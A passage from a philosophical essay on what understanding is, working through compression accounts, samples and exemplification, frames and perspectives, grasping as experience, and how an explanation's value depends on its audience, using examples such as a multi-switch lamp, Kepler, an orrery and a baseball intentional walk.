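| up | down | blown | dark |
| down | up | blown | dark |
| down | down | blown | dark |

Max memorises these as eight sentences. Ruth knows how the lamp works: it gets no current without the fuse, and while the fuse is intact, flipping either switch turns a lit lamp dark and a dark lamp lit. Both can say what the lamp does in any of the eight cases, and both can answer what-if questions. If both switches are up and somebody asks what would have happened with the second one down, Max finds the right sentence and answers that the lamp would have been lit. Within the eight cases, Woodward's questions therefore don't distinguish someone who has the structure from someone who has the list.

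Now an electrician adds a third switch to the same circuit, which makes 16 cases. None of Max's sentences mentions a third switch, so nothing about the new lamp follows from them. He might guess that the old sentences still hold while the new switch is down, but that guess is about how the new switch works, which his list doesn't cover.

Ruth can say at once that the lamp is dark in the eight cases with a blown fuse. For the other eight, she knows she needs to ask what the new switch does. If flipping it reverses the lamp, as flipping the others does, the lamp is lit when exactly one switch is up or all three are. If the electrician instead kept the rule "exactly one switch up", the lamp is dark when all three are up. The two possibilities differ only in that case, so Ruth can find out which is right by putting all three switches up and looking at the lamp.

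If there are *n* causes with two states each, they give 2ⁿ cases, so each added cause doubles Max's list. If each new switch reverses the lamp, Ruth's rule is still that the lamp is lit when an odd number of switches are up and the fuse is intact. Nineteen switches and a fuse give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 cases. At five seconds a sentence, Max would need about two months to read his list aloud once without stopping.

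A reductionist will answer that Max has learned the wrong sentences. Ruth's rule is itself a short proposition, and once Max knows it, he knows something from which all of the million answers follow. This answer is right about the lamp, since that example gives no reason to think that Ruth's advantage lies in anything a sentence couldn't state.

Max still has to apply the rule to a new case. If seven switches on a panel are up, he has to count them, notice that seven is odd, check the fuse and conclude that the lamp is lit. Carroll's dialogue shows that giving him another sentence can't replace this step. But the step is so short that anyone who believes the rule can presumably take it, and to that extent the lamp is an easy case for the reductionist.

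A rule is harder to apply when the new case isn't described in the rule's own terms. Suppose the electrician replaces the fuse with a circuit breaker and one of the switches with a push button, which has no "up" or "down". Ruth sees that a tripped breaker does what a blown fuse did, and that each push counts as a flip. Max can learn a sentence about each replacement, but he will need another for the next one. Other rules, like the axioms behind a hard theorem, are short but have consequences that are hard to derive.

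The lamp example therefore supports the insufficiency claim better than it supports the structure claim. Whatever finite list Max learns, someone can present a new case, and he has to work out for himself how the list applies to it. A defender of the ability claim can also use this point if the ability to apply a rule to new cases goes beyond the short steps that come with believing the rule.

### Understanding as compression

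Ruth's rule replaces a million sentences with one, and some writers think understanding consists in this kind of compression. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, trace the idea through information theory and computer science, where the mathematician Gregory Chaitin summed it up as "comprehension is compression". Wilkenfeld later brought it into the philosophy of understanding. As Queloz and Beckmann summarise his view, a person understands a phenomenon to the extent that she has a representation and a process for using it that together generate useful information about the phenomenon from a shorter description. A compact core is enough if she can recover the facts she needs from it.

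Queloz and Beckmann accept that understanding and compression are connected but deny that they are the same thing. Their main example is Johannes Kepler, who reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's observations of the planets to three laws. A stenographer could also have shortened Brahe's records by rewriting them in shorthand, but only Kepler's laws make it possible to work out where Venus will be next month. In their view, a system understands a domain if and only if it has a mental model that is sensitive to the domain's structure and that helps it to predict and compress data from the domain. The model comes first and makes compression possible, because what the system can predict doesn't need to be stored separately.

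They express the saving with a formula from information theory. Let L stand for the length of a description in bits, D for the data and M for the model. The model compresses the data if

L(M) + L(D|M) < L(D).

Here L(D|M) is the length of what one still has to write down given the model. For the lamp with twenty causes, the data are 1,048,576 entries of "lit" or "dark" in an agreed order, at one bit each. The sentence "The lamp is lit when an odd number of switches are up and the fuse is intact." has 77 characters, or 616 bits at the usual eight bits a character. It determines every entry, so L(D|M) is zero, and the full description takes 616 bits instead of more than a million.

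When a model is imperfect, L(D|M) measures how much the data surprise someone who relies on it. Each outcome adds −log₂ P bits, where P is the probability that person gave it. In the lamp example with eight cases, someone who gives "lit" and "dark" equal chances has a total of 8 bits, one for each case. For someone who has noticed only that the lamp is lit in a quarter of the cases, each of the two lit cases adds 2 bits and each of the six dark ones adds about 0.4, for a total of about 6.5 bits. Ruth's total is zero because the lamp never surprises her.

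A person can only find a short rule if there is one, and usually there isn't. If a builder tossed a coin for each case to decide whether the lamp is lit, he could produce any of 2ᴺ tables, where N is the number of cases. There are fewer than 2ᴺ⁻¹⁰ descriptions that are more than ten bits shorter than the table, so fewer than one table in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. For nearly all such lamps, Ruth could do no better than Max, and on a compression account neither of them would understand why the lamp is lit in one case and dark in another. That seems right, since there is no pattern to understand.

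### Depth, and the signs of it

The formula also suggests a way to measure depth of understanding. For Queloz and Beckmann, one person understands more deeply than another if her model is more compressed, new data surprise her less, and the model applies to a wider range of data. For example, Brahe recorded the planets' past positions, Kepler could predict their future positions, and Newton's laws also covered moons, comets and tides.

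All three measures improve together in this series, though not always in other cases. A very large climate model may predict well even though nobody can grasp it as a whole, while a historian's rough scheme for how empires fall is easy to hold in mind but predicts little. Queloz and Beckmann call the first kind of understanding "opaque" and the second "schematic", and they put many present-day neural networks in the same category as the climate model. They let the weight given to simplicity vary, so a physicist looking for a unifying law may set it high and an ethnographer may set it low. The account therefore ranks some cases clearly, but the ranking of others depends on what the person wants the model for.

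In *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, Wei (2026) instead grades understanding using a formal logic whose levels stand for increasingly demanding standards of explanation. At the first level, a person has an explanation of why something is so, like the boy who knows about the wiring. At the second, she also has, roughly, an explanation of why the first explanation works. Ideal understanding would meet the standard at every finite level. The logic gives a low grade to explanations that cover several possibilities without choosing between them, such as "lightning, arson or a campfire" for a forest fire. Wei deliberately leaves open what makes one standard more demanding than another, which the compression accounts try to explain.

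On any of these accounts, nobody can observe another person's mental model directly, so people have to judge by signs. Queloz and Beckmann list five: a concise explanation from principles, correct predictions, success with hard, unfamiliar problems, good answers to what-if questions, and mistakes that follow a pattern. The lamp shows why patterned mistakes are informative. Suppose it has three switches and lights when an odd number are up and the fuse is intact. Someone who wrongly believes that exactly one switch must be up will make a mistake only when all three are up and the fuse is intact. If Max has instead memorised the 16 cases and forgotten a few, his mistakes could fall anywhere among them.

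Here Queloz and Beckmann differ from philosophers such as Robert Brandom, who hold that understanding just is practical mastery. Queloz and Beckmann object that two people can achieve the same success in different ways, and that the difference shows when conditions change. On their view, most of Hills's six abilities would be signs of understanding, and the mental model would be the understanding itself. A person can also understand something without being able to explain it. A chess grandmaster, for example, may have an excellent model of a position but be unable to put it into words. Predictions about unfamiliar cases are then better evidence of understanding, and researchers use them in simulation tests of explanations of AI models.

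### A very large table and a rule that nobody uses

A lookup table is a good test of these accounts because it gives correct answers without compression. If Max memorises all 1,048,576 sentences, he makes no mistakes and can answer every what-if question about the twenty causes. He then understands the lamp on an account based only on those answers, but on the compression accounts he has gained no understanding, because his model is as long as the data. He would begin to understand the lamp if he shortened the model a little by noticing that the lamp is dark in every case with a blown fuse, which is half the list.

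This verdict seems right about Max but is harder to accept about Kelp's all-knowing agent, who would fail to understand a subject merely because they have room to store every fact about it separately.

Small systems raise a different difficulty. The table for the lamp with two switches takes 8 bits, while Ruth's sentence takes 616. Even with nine causes the table takes only 512 bits, so the sentence is shorter only when there are ten or more. Yet Ruth surely understands the lamp with two switches. A defender can reply that her rule covers all lamps of this kind, so one should count the data from all of them, or that the rule would be much shorter in a language with a single sign for "an odd number of". Both replies are fair, but they make how far Ruth's knowledge compresses the data on this lamp depend on which other lamps one includes and which language one uses.

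The opposite case is someone who has a rule but doesn't use it. Lack of use alone doesn't rule out understanding, since an electrician who retires and never sees the lamp again still understands it. But suppose Nell has memorised Ruth's sentence and can't apply it to any panel. The formula gives the same figures for her as for Ruth, because it depends only on the lengths of the sentence and the table. Wilkenfeld can answer that Nell has the representation but lacks the process for using it. Queloz and Beckmann can answer that she has a sentence but no mental model, since a model has to help its owner predict. I think both answers are correct, but both distinguish Nell from Ruth by an ability rather than by compression.

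Something similar happens when a rule is economical but awkward to use. The logician Henry Sheffer showed that "and", "or", "not" and the other usual connectives can all be defined from a single connective, written ↑, which means "not both". In this notation, "exactly one of A and B" becomes (A↑(B↑B))↑((A↑A)↑B). Someone who had to use that formula to read the lamp's two switches would be slow. Queloz and Beckmann reply that the single connective shortens the model but lengthens everything one says with it, so the total grows. But one could define "exactly one of" once and then use the abbreviation, which would add little length. The formula is a problem mostly because people can't easily think with it. Queloz and Beckmann recognise this too, since they hold that people must be able to manipulate their models in thought.

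They conclude that, in the sense that interests them most, to explain something is to try to get another person to form a model of it. The attempt succeeds when she has the model and can use it to be less surprised. By that standard, the same 77 characters succeed as an explanation for Ruth but not for Nell.

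## Understanding gained from examples, images and ways of seeing

One sentence is enough to state how Ruth's lamp works, but a description such as "a warm grey with some green in it" fits many paints. Paint shops therefore hand out colour cards, which show customers what a page of description would leave open. Some philosophers think that explanations often work like this and convey things that their sentences don't state.

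### What a sample shows

Building on Nelson Goodman's work, Elgin (2011) argues in *Making Manifest* that a sample exemplifies a property if it has that property and also refers to it. Seersucker can't exemplify herringbone tweed, because it isn't tweed. A tailor's swatch of tweed is square and frayed at the edges, but it isn't a sample of squareness or fraying, because it doesn't refer to them. The exemplified properties need not be the obvious ones. The most obvious property of a manufacturing process may be its noise, but for a safety inspector the process may exemplify a barely detectable weakness that a saboteur could exploit. Similarly, the clots and dribbles in Jackson Pollock's painting *Number One* make viewers notice the viscosity that all paint has.

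It sounds odd to say that a piece of cloth refers to anything. Textor (2008) finds several flaws in Goodman's account and builds an alternative on Paul Grice's idea that people can communicate something by giving an audience evidence. On that approach, the tailor uses the swatch to communicate. On either account, the customer has to decide which of the swatch's properties matter, and how precisely. She may take it as a sample of herringbone in general, or of this particular brown and blue herringbone. In another setting, the same swatch could exemplify a good potholder or a ridiculous fabric for an evening gown. Shop customs settle most of these questions for cloth and paint. But when a naturalist points out a poison ivy plant in the woods, his companions may wonder whether the size of the leaves matters. People have the same difficulty when they look at examples of inputs that activate a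 feature in a neural network.

People can demonstrate a property that they have no name for. A physical therapist can show a patient how to move his shoulder, and then show him a slightly different movement to avoid, without having words for the difference. The patient can recognise the right movement next time. What he has learned may still be a proposition, which he could express as "This movement will help my shoulder." But the word "this" depends on the demonstration for its meaning, so he couldn't have learned the proposition from a leaflet without pictures.

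Elgin discusses a work by the Italian artist Alighiero Boetti that consists of two almost identical red panels. Each bears the name and code number of its paint, 60 1232 on one and 60 1305 on the other. Someone who has only read the codes knows exactly which paints Boetti used, and could order them, but doesn't know how the two reds differ to the eye. Samples therefore support a limited version of the insufficiency claim, that no list of sentences gives a reader what the panels give if the list has to make sense without colours beside it. Samples give little support to the structure claim, because a viewer may simply believe, of the two colours in front of her, that one is slightly darker.

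Scientists use samples to find out things nobody yet knows. To learn whether bisphenol-A, a chemical in some plastics, causes cancer, they can take genetically identical mice, keep them in identical conditions and give half of them massive doses. No wild mouse lives like this, but Elgin argues that the artificial conditions remove other influences on the animals' health and so make the chemical's effect easier to see. The scientists have to assume, though, that mice resemble people in the relevant respects, and that a large dose over a short time resembles a small dose over a long one. If either assumption is false, the result will mislead them even though it looks just as clear.

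Elgin also counts mathematical proofs as samples. Mathematicians value a second proof of a theorem they already accept, which would be strange if they only wanted to know that it was true. She says the new proof exemplifies different relations among mathematical truths. A reductionist can agree and add that the mathematicians have learned further truths about what follows from what.

### A model of the planets

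Peter Lipton argued that people can gain understanding without an explanation, and one of his examples was the backward motion of the planets. Mars usually drifts in one direction against the stars, but about every two years it reverses for some ten weeks. A person may see why when she watches a planetarium show or an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, but still be unable to put the reason into words. Lipton thought she still understands, because she has gained the information about causes that a good explanation would have given her.

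One can, however, state what the orrery shows. The earth is closer to the sun than Mars is, and goes round faster. Suppose the earth has just passed between the sun and Mars. A month later it has gone about 30 degrees round the sun, while Mars has gone only about 16. The earth is now ahead, so an observer on it has to look slightly backwards to see Mars. If both orbits are circles, Mars will appear about 8 degrees behind where it was a month earlier, although it has been moving forwards the whole time.

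So at least some of what the orrery conveys is propositional, even though it isn't made of sentences. This is consistent with Lipton's view that understanding is a kind of knowledge, a view McSweeney also attributes to him in *Why Mary Left Her Room*. Like the chess grandmaster, the person watching the orrery may understand more than she can say. Whether she has understood "without explanation" depends on what counts as an explanation. She has if an explanation must be an argument, because nobody has given her one, but in a looser sense whoever turned the orrery's handle has explained the motion of Mars to her.

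She also needs to know which properties of the orrery to ignore. Its planets are far too large for the distances between them, and brass arms hold them in place. A child who took the orrery as a sample of those properties too would form false beliefs about the solar system.

### Frames and perspectives

Samples and models direct attention to particular properties, but Elisabeth Camp is more interested in lasting habits of attention. In *Perspectives and Frames in Pursuit of Ultimate Understanding* (2019), she calls a person's intuitive way of thinking about one subject a characterization. Somebody's characterization of Barack Obama, for example, includes facts about his career, how he looks and talks, and the feelings he arouses. Some of these features are more prominent than others, meaning they come to mind more quickly. Some are more central, meaning they explain more of the others. Camp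 suggests a rough measure of a feature's centrality, which is how much the rest of the person's thinking would have to change if she stopped believing that Obama had it.

Obama's ears stand out to many people, but they explain nothing about him. A caricaturist can make them seem to fit with the rest of him by drawing them so that they suggest a nerdy resemblance to Mr Spock in *Star Trek*. Camp calls such a drawing a frame. Slogans, metaphors and diagrams can also be frames. A frame expresses a perspective, which is an open-ended disposition to characterize things by noticing certain features, weighing them in certain ways and connecting them with others.

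Camp's best example is in *Imaginative Frames for Scientific Inquiry* (2020), which takes it from Helen Longino and Ruth Doell. Anthropologists have proposed two theories of how early humans came to use tools. On both, men hunted, women gathered, and tool use helps explain why humans developed flexible intelligence. The first theory makes hunting central, so stone tools are prominent, because they work better than sticks for hunting. The second makes gathering central. Pregnancy and breastfeeding put women under nutritional stress, and sticks and reeds helped them dig up roots and carry and prepare food.

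Suppose archaeologists find stone blades but no sticks at a very old site. The hunting theorist may conclude that tool use began with the blades. The gathering theorist may reply that wooden sticks would have rotted, and that people had probably been digging with them long before they made blades. Each can accept the facts the other emphasises without changing her mind, because she can treat them as unimportant. Camp concludes that it is hard to decide between the theories by appealing directly to demonstrable facts.

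Part of this disagreement is about what is true. "Hunting did more than gathering to develop the use of tools" is a proposition, although evidence for or against it is hard to find. Camp thinks one could in principle write down even the whole content of a characterization, with numbers for how prominent each feature is and arrows for what explains what, as long as the sentences could point to images and feelings. But a person could endorse all of it without having the characterization, because she might not actually think that way. Camp compares this with the well-known drawing that people can see as either a young woman or an old one. Somebody who sees only the young woman can believe others who tell her that the necklace is also the old woman's mouth, and still not see the old woman. Further remarks may help, but none is sure to work. Conversely, a person can reject a stereotype and find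 that it still affects what he notices.

Camp thinks a perspective has no content to write down, so it goes further beyond any list. People can share one without sharing the beliefs that seem to define it. She cites a 2008 Pew survey in which 51 per cent of American evangelicals said that religions other than Christianity can lead to eternal life. In a later Pew survey, 95 per cent of evangelical leaders said that beliefs like this one are incompatible with being a good evangelical. Camp counts both groups as evangelicals because they notice, care about and respond to many of the same things. The hunting theorist's perspective also includes how she would deal with sites that nobody has found yet. A finite list of her present opinions can't cover all of these, since more sites may always turn up.

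This supports the insufficiency claim, though in much the same way as an ability account does. If we added a sentence such as "treat hunting as the main cause", as a reductionist will suggest, the reader would still have to apply it, as with Carroll's Tortoise, and it takes some judgment to see what a pile of broken shells has to do with hunting. *What's in a perspective?* argues that Camp's account of what a perspective consists in lacks the resources to analyse what happens when people with different perspectives meet and clash, and proposes an alternative, the "agenda view".

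A frame, such as a metaphor, can convey a perspective and make a claim at the same time. Camp (2008), in *Showing, Telling and Seeing*, rejects the view that metaphors only produce perspectives. When Romeo says that Juliet is the sun, he makes the true-or-false claim that she is more beautiful than the other girls of Verona, much as the sun is brighter than the moon and the planets. The metaphor also suggests that being near her feels like standing in warm sunlight, and his listeners can find further resemblances.

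Scientists usually try to remove this freedom. In 1904 J. J. Thomson pictured the atom as a plum pudding, with electrons embedded like raisins in a sphere of positive charge. In 1913, after Ernest Rutherford had found that the positive charge sits in a small nucleus, Niels Bohr compared the atom to the solar system. Physicists took from Bohr's comparison the definite claim that an attractive force holds the electrons in orbit, and ignored the colours and temperatures of the planets. Camp agrees that scientists tend to discard frames once they have extracted the claims, but she thinks some frames are useful early on because they are vague. When biologists began to speak of a genetic code, they knew little about genes or codes, so the metaphor could suggest where to look before anybody had a hypothesis to test. A biologist who understood the metaphor at that stage gained a direction for research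 but learned few facts about genes.

### Grasping as a kind of experience

The person who suddenly sees the old woman in the drawing has a new experience. Some philosophers think that grasping is always a matter of experience. McSweeney builds her account on David Bourget's 2017 theory and repeats several of his examples. In one, Jane has smoked for fifteen years and knows all about the dangers, but she quits only when a colleague who smokes gets lung cancer. In another, a person reads that the sun's volume is about 1,300,000 times the earth's. She believes it, but it means little to her until she sees a scale model in a museum.

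Bourget holds that to grasp a proposition is to have a conscious experience with that proposition as its content. He argues against the view that grasping is an ability to draw inferences. A person who knows that the sun's volume is 1.4 billion billion cubic kilometres can apparently draw all the relevant inferences, yet she hardly grasps how big that is. And someone who looks at an irregular piece of paper grasps its shape at once but may not be able to infer much about it.

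McSweeney thinks experience is not enough for grasping a proposition. She imagines an expert who has learned everything about agave plants from books without pictures. The expert knows that one species has wider leaves than another, but when she sees the two plants side by side, she can't tell which is which. She has both the thought and the experience, but she hasn't connected them. McSweeney therefore adds a third element, adapted from Edmund Husserl's notion of fulfilment. A person grasps a proposition by matching what she is thinking about with what she perceives or imagines. The museum visitor does this when she looks at the model and takes it to show what she had read.

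The two philosophers also disagree about partial grasp. In Bourget's example, a basketball stands for the sun and an apple seed for the earth. The sun has about 1,300,000 times the earth's volume, which makes it about 109 times as wide, so at that scale the earth should be about two millimetres across. An apple seed is bigger than that. Bourget would say that someone who looks at the ball and the seed fully grasps a vaguer proposition, perhaps that the sun is enormously bigger than the earth. McSweeney thinks the viewer may partly grasp the original proposition about volume, and will grasp it better each time she matches it with a different experience. McSweeney's account fits better with how people learn, since a botanist who has studied both drawings and living plants seems to know the same facts better than one who has seen only drawings.

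These accounts support the insufficiency claim in their own way, because a person can believe any number of propositions without having the matching experiences. They don't support the structure claim, since McSweeney says that propositions are what people grasp. A reductionist can reply, as Stanley and Williamson did about know-how, that the museum visitor knows the same fact under a new mode of presentation, though she didn't get that mode of presentation from reading the figure on a page.

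However, experience probably does not separate the classmate from the reciter. The classmate can answer a new question about the tides, though she has no special experience of them and may never have seen the sea. McSweeney says she is describing understanding *that* something is so, in a deeper sense than the traveller's "I understand that my flight was cancelled". For example, she understands very well that she has an oncoming migraine, because she can feel it, but she has almost no idea why she has it. McSweeney allows that the two sides may be talking about different things, and this seems likely. Jane's experience explains why she took the danger seriously, but it taught her nothing more about how smoking causes cancer.

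### Whether novels teach anything

Jerome Stolnitz argued in *On the Cognitive Triviality of Art* (1992) that what people learn from novels is hardly worth having. In *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, pride and prejudice keep Elizabeth Bennet and Mr Darcy apart, but this is true only in the story, since neither of them existed. To get a truth about the real world, the reader has to generalise to something like "pride and prejudice can keep attractive people apart", which she already knew before she opened the book.

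Stolnitz is right that his sentence about Elizabeth and Darcy is trivial, but the usual reply is that the reader gained something other than that sentence. Elgin describes the Judson Dance Theater, a 1960s group that used only everyday movements, such as walking, climbing and carrying a mattress. Everybody knows that mattresses are awkward to carry, but people carrying one are thinking about getting it upstairs, so they don't notice the constant small adjustments that keep them from falling over. A theatre audience, with nothing else to look at, does notice them. Elgin similarly says that the second movement of Tchaikovsky's Sixth Symphony, which sounds like a waltz but has five beats to the bar instead of three, may exemplify the feeling of always being out of step with the world. "Some people feel out of step" is as trivial as Stolnitz's sentence, but it leaves out what the feeling is like.

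Camp would add that a novel can convey a perspective. In a psychologically rich story, she says, readers come to anticipate how the narrator would judge people in the real world. Stories can also show how events fit together, which Camp, in *Stories and Selves*, calls "configurational comprehension". In *Pride and Prejudice*, the charming Wickham tells Elizabeth that Darcy has treated him badly. Elizabeth and many first-time readers believe him on the same thin evidence. When the truth comes out, these readers have made Elizabeth's mistake as well as read about it. This plausibly improves their understanding without teaching them a new general truth about prejudice.

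If this is what novels offer, different readers will gain different things, since a reader who distrusted Wickham from the start hasn't made the mistake. Elgin expects such variation in the arts. In an electrocardiogram, which records a heartbeat as a jagged line, only the height and spacing of the waves matter, but in a drawing by Hokusai the thickness of the line, the colour and even the weave of the paper may matter too. Critics have never agreed on exactly what Debussy's *La Mer* exemplifies, and she thinks this may even be a merit of the piece, whereas the same disagreement about an experiment would suggest a flaw in it. Christoph Baumberger and Jukka Mikkonen have also argued that art and literature can improve a person's understanding even when they add no new truths to it.

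The reply to Stolnitz raises a problem. If nobody can state what readers gain, and the gain differs from reader to reader, it is hard to distinguish a reader who has understood something from one who has only enjoyed the book. Elgin answers that people test what they take from art against more art and the rest of their experience. But she also quotes Goodman's remark that after an hour at an exhibition of abstract painting, everything seems to turn into geometric patches or swirling circles. The exhibition has certainly changed what the visitor notices, but it isn't obvious that he understands what he sees any better.

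### Misleading frames that feel right

Even a bad frame can make facts seem to fit together. Hempel and Trout already distrusted the feeling of understanding, and it is a particular problem for these accounts because they hold that part of understanding lies in things the reader can't fully state and so can't easily check.

Requiring every representation to be strictly true doesn't avoid the problem. Elgin argues that a false idealization can still give insight into the features it shares with its target, because exemplification is selective. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports her example of a child who believes that humans descended from apes. Strictly, humans and the other great apes descended from a common ancestor that wasn't an ape, but the child is much closer to the truth than someone who thinks humans didn't evolve. Elgin even counts samples such as paint chips as fictions.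 Camp disagrees, because leaving something out differs from saying something false. A paint chip leaves out the size of the wall, whereas a physicist who sets friction to zero describes a world that doesn't exist. Camp seems right, since a customer can use a paint chip without believing anything false. Even the physicist can avoid a false belief as long as she remembers that real surfaces have friction.

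A frame can mislead even when every statement is true. Camp's example is a speaker who remarks that Barack Obama's middle name is Hussein and adds, "I'm just saying." The fact is correct, but the speaker offers it as a frame that invites listeners to think of Obama as foreign and untrustworthy. Camp warns that frames can blind people to facts that don't fit and make them complacent. She proposes judging frames by what people can do with them, such as making accurate predictions, and by whether their categories match how features are distributed in the world. She also recommends trying a conflicting frame. The hunting theorist could spend a week looking at her evidence as the gathering theorist does. These are sensible tests, and none relies on how convincing the frame feels.

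McSweeney accepts that a person can grasp something false. She imagines two people watching the video of George Floyd's murder by a police officer. Emma already believes that racist police violence is widespread, and the video helps her grasp that. Jim believes that the problem is a few bad officers, and the same video helps him grasp that. In another example, someone whose vaccinated parent dies of covid becomes more confident in the false belief that the vaccines don't prevent deaths. On her account, the grasping in such cases is not defective, because grasping has no essential connection with truth or evidence.

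This makes her account consistent, but it also makes grasping unlikely to be the whole of understanding. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a state that Wayne Riggs calls "intelligibility" and Grimm calls "subjective understanding", in which things make sense to a person whether or not they are true. The encyclopedia gives reasons to doubt that this state should be called understanding. One is that people take back their claims to understand. A student who gets a bad grade may say, "I thought I understood this subject, but I don't." If it were enough for the subject to make sense to her, she would have no reason to take back her claim. Vivid experience may still improve the understanding of someone who already has the facts right.

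What a sample can show about the rest depends on the assumptions behind it. A mine inspector whose air sample contains 0.002 per cent carbon monoxide knows about the air at one spot, but he may be wrong about the air lower down. A paint card can look perfect under the lights of the shop and dull in a north-facing bedroom. The customer can test the colour by painting a patch of the wall and looking at it in the evening, and the hunting and gathering theorists can test their ideas by predicting what they will find at the next site. A reader of *Pride and Prejudice* may have no closer test than whether she judges the next charming stranger more carefully.

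## What the reader must supply for an explanation to work

A reader who distrusted Wickham from the start gains less from *Pride and Prejudice* than one who believed him. Explanations made of plain statements also help some readers more than others. Boyd's *Testifying Understanding* (2017) gives an example from baseball. A pitcher deliberately throws four "balls" (pitches that miss the target area), so the batter gets a free walk to first base. A puzzled spectator asks why he would help his opponent. Her friend explains that the batter is an excellent hitter who might bring home the runner on third base, that the next batter is poor, and that the inning will end as soon as one more player is out.

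The spectator now understands, but a visitor who has never seen baseball and doesn't know what an inning is could hear the same explanation and get almost nothing from it. A coach would also get nothing from it, because she had already expected the walk.

The cognitive gain from an explanation E for a reader r is what r understands after E, minus what r understood before it. If U stands for r's understanding of the thing explained,

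G(E, r) = U(r after E) − U(r before E).

Suppose we ask each listener ten what-if questions before and after the explanation, such as whether the pitcher would have done the same if the next batter had been the better hitter. In an invented example, the visitor's score might go from 0 to 1, the spectator's from 3 to 8, and the coach's from 10 to 10. The visitor and the coach gain nearly the same amount, although the visitor understands almost nothing and the coach almost everything, so anyone who measures the gain should also report the scores before and after. The sentence about Perelman and the Poincaré conjecture similarly gives hardly any gain to Terence Tao, who already knows it, or to the bored fourteen-year-old.

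The gain can also be negative. The visitor might conclude that good batters get a free base as a reward, and then answer worse than if he had guessed. The subtraction also oversimplifies by treating understanding as a single quantity. The coach's score can't rise above 10, but she may have learned something the ten questions don't cover, such as that this pitcher is cautious.

Malfatti's (2019) model in *On Understanding and Testimony* helps explain why the visitor and the coach gain so little. In this model, a person understands a fact when it fits with what they already accept. The model represents what they accept as a pair ⟨B, R⟩, where B is the set of things they accept and R is the set of relations among those things, such as one being evidence for another. A new fact fails to fit if the person couldn't have derived it from what they already accept, if it contradicts something in B,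 or if it is so isolated that they can't use it for anything.

The spectator was puzzled because she believed that pitchers always try to keep batters off the bases, and she had just watched one do the opposite. After the explanation, she believes that they try to stop the other side from scoring, usually by keeping batters off the bases. The visitor can't connect the explanation to anything else he knows, so he can repeat it but not use it. The coach could already derive the walk from what she knew.

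An explanation can also help by changing only R. Suppose the spectator had known the rules and both batters' records but hadn't connected them. Her friend could then have helped her understand the walk just by saying, "Look who's batting next," even though the remark gives no reason and she may have already known who was next. A reductionist can reply that she has learned a new proposition, that the next batter's weakness is part of the reason for the walk. That is true, but her friend didn't state it. She worked it out herself, and somebody with a different background wouldn't have.

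### The reader's background, question and skills

Philosophers may mean several things when they say that explanation depends on its audience. The least controversial is that a reader's background affects whether she understands an explanation. Psychologists have tested this in experiments on readers with different amounts of prior knowledge. Hempel could have accepted this claim without changing his theory of explanation.

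Bas van Fraassen argued in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, so a statement counts as an explanation only relative to a question. The words of a why-question don't fully determine its meaning. "Why did the pitcher walk this batter?" may mean "why this batter and not the next one?" or "why walk him and not try to get him out?" Van Fraassen calls the set of alternatives the contrast class. The questioner also expects the answer to be relevant in a particular way. "Because the heart pumps it" and "to bring oxygen to the tissues" may both be true answers to why blood circulates through the body, but a student who wants to know the mechanism is asking for the first.

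Whether a fact explains a decision depends on the reader's question as well as their background knowledge. Suppose a model refuses a man a loan. One auditor may want to know why it refused him but accepted his neighbour, and another why it refused him outright instead of offering a smaller sum. Both may have the background to understand the sentence "his income was low". But if he and his neighbour earn the same, his low income can't explain why the model treated them differently, though it may explain why it didn't offer him a smaller sum.

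Achinstein treats explaining as an act, and he distinguishes whether an explanation is correct from whether it is a good one to give a particular audience. The friend's account of the walk is correct no matter who hears it. But it is a poor explanation for the coach, because she already understands, and for a fan who understands the tactics and wants to know how such an odd rule came about.

In *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (2005), Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks call a theory intelligible to scientists in a given context if those scientists can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculations. One of their examples is the theory that a gas consists of fast-moving molecules. Someone familiar with it can see that heating a gas in a closed container makes the molecules move faster, so they hit the walls harder and more often, and the pressure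 rises. Someone else may only be able to put numbers into the gas law. If the temperature goes from 300 to 330 kelvin, she will correctly calculate that the pressure rises by 10 per cent, but she didn't know before calculating whether it would rise or fall. By this criterion the theory is intelligible to the first person, but the second person's use of the gas law doesn't show that the theory is intelligible to her.

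Intelligibility in this sense can change while the theory stays the same. Christiaan Huygens thought it absurd that bodies could attract each other across empty space, as Newton's theory seemed to require. Later physicists grew up with the idea and reasoned with it easily. De Regt and Dieks take such cases to show that no single property, such as being easy to picture, makes a theory intelligible to everyone. Their criterion concerns what people can do with a theory in general, so a physicist who finds the theory of gases perfectly intelligible may still not follow a badly written page about it.

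### What a reader can notice

Writers on hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, add that readers always bring earlier judgments, cultural assumptions and habits of language to a text, and that these affect what they can notice, question and learn (summarised in Razeghi 2026, *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI*). Friedrich Schleiermacher, who made hermeneutics into a general theory of communication in the early nineteenth century, emphasised that readers understand the parts of a text through an idea of the whole, and correct that idea as they read. Later writers call this the hermeneutic circle. In *Truth and Method* (1960), Hans-Georg Gadamer argued that readers' assumptions, which he called "prejudices", both limit understanding and make it possible, because a reader who expected nothing would have no questions to put to the text.

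Suppose the visitor hears that the pitcher "threw four balls" and thinks of four round objects. The sentence makes sense to him, so he doesn't ask what it means. He suspects that "ball" has another meaning here only when the batter walks to first base and nobody tries to stop him. He then has to revise his idea of both the word and the game.

The visitor's mistake differs from simply lacking a concept, because he thought he had understood. A reader who meets the word "allophone" for the first time usually knows that she doesn't know it, and can look it up. Experts can make the visitor's mistake too. A coach who is sure that she is watching the usual tactic may not notice that the pitcher has hurt his arm and can't throw straight. If somebody tells her, "He isn't doing this on purpose, look at his elbow", she could learn a good deal from it, but she may dismiss it because she thinks she already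 understands.

Razeghi applies these ideas to people who use language models to interpret laws and other texts. A user may treat a model's fluent reading of a statute as settled and never learn that lawyers could defend a different reading. Razeghi therefore recommends that such systems show several labelled readings, each with the passages that support it. Razeghi's argument for this is conceptual rather than experimental. Readers' assumptions could also affect which of the readings they take seriously.

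### Whether this makes explanation subjective

Hempel wanted objective tests of explanations, so he didn't want what counts as an explanation to depend on the audience. He compared explanations to mathematical proofs. The same proof may convince one student and baffle another, but logicians can define a valid proof without mentioning students. Hempel thought philosophers should define scientific explanation the same way.

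According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Friedman argued in 1974 that understanding can have a psychological element without being merely subjective, just as knowledge involves belief but the believer doesn't decide what counts as knowledge. In general, something can be relative to a person without that person deciding it, as the right dose of a medicine depends on the patient's weight but not on the patient's opinion.

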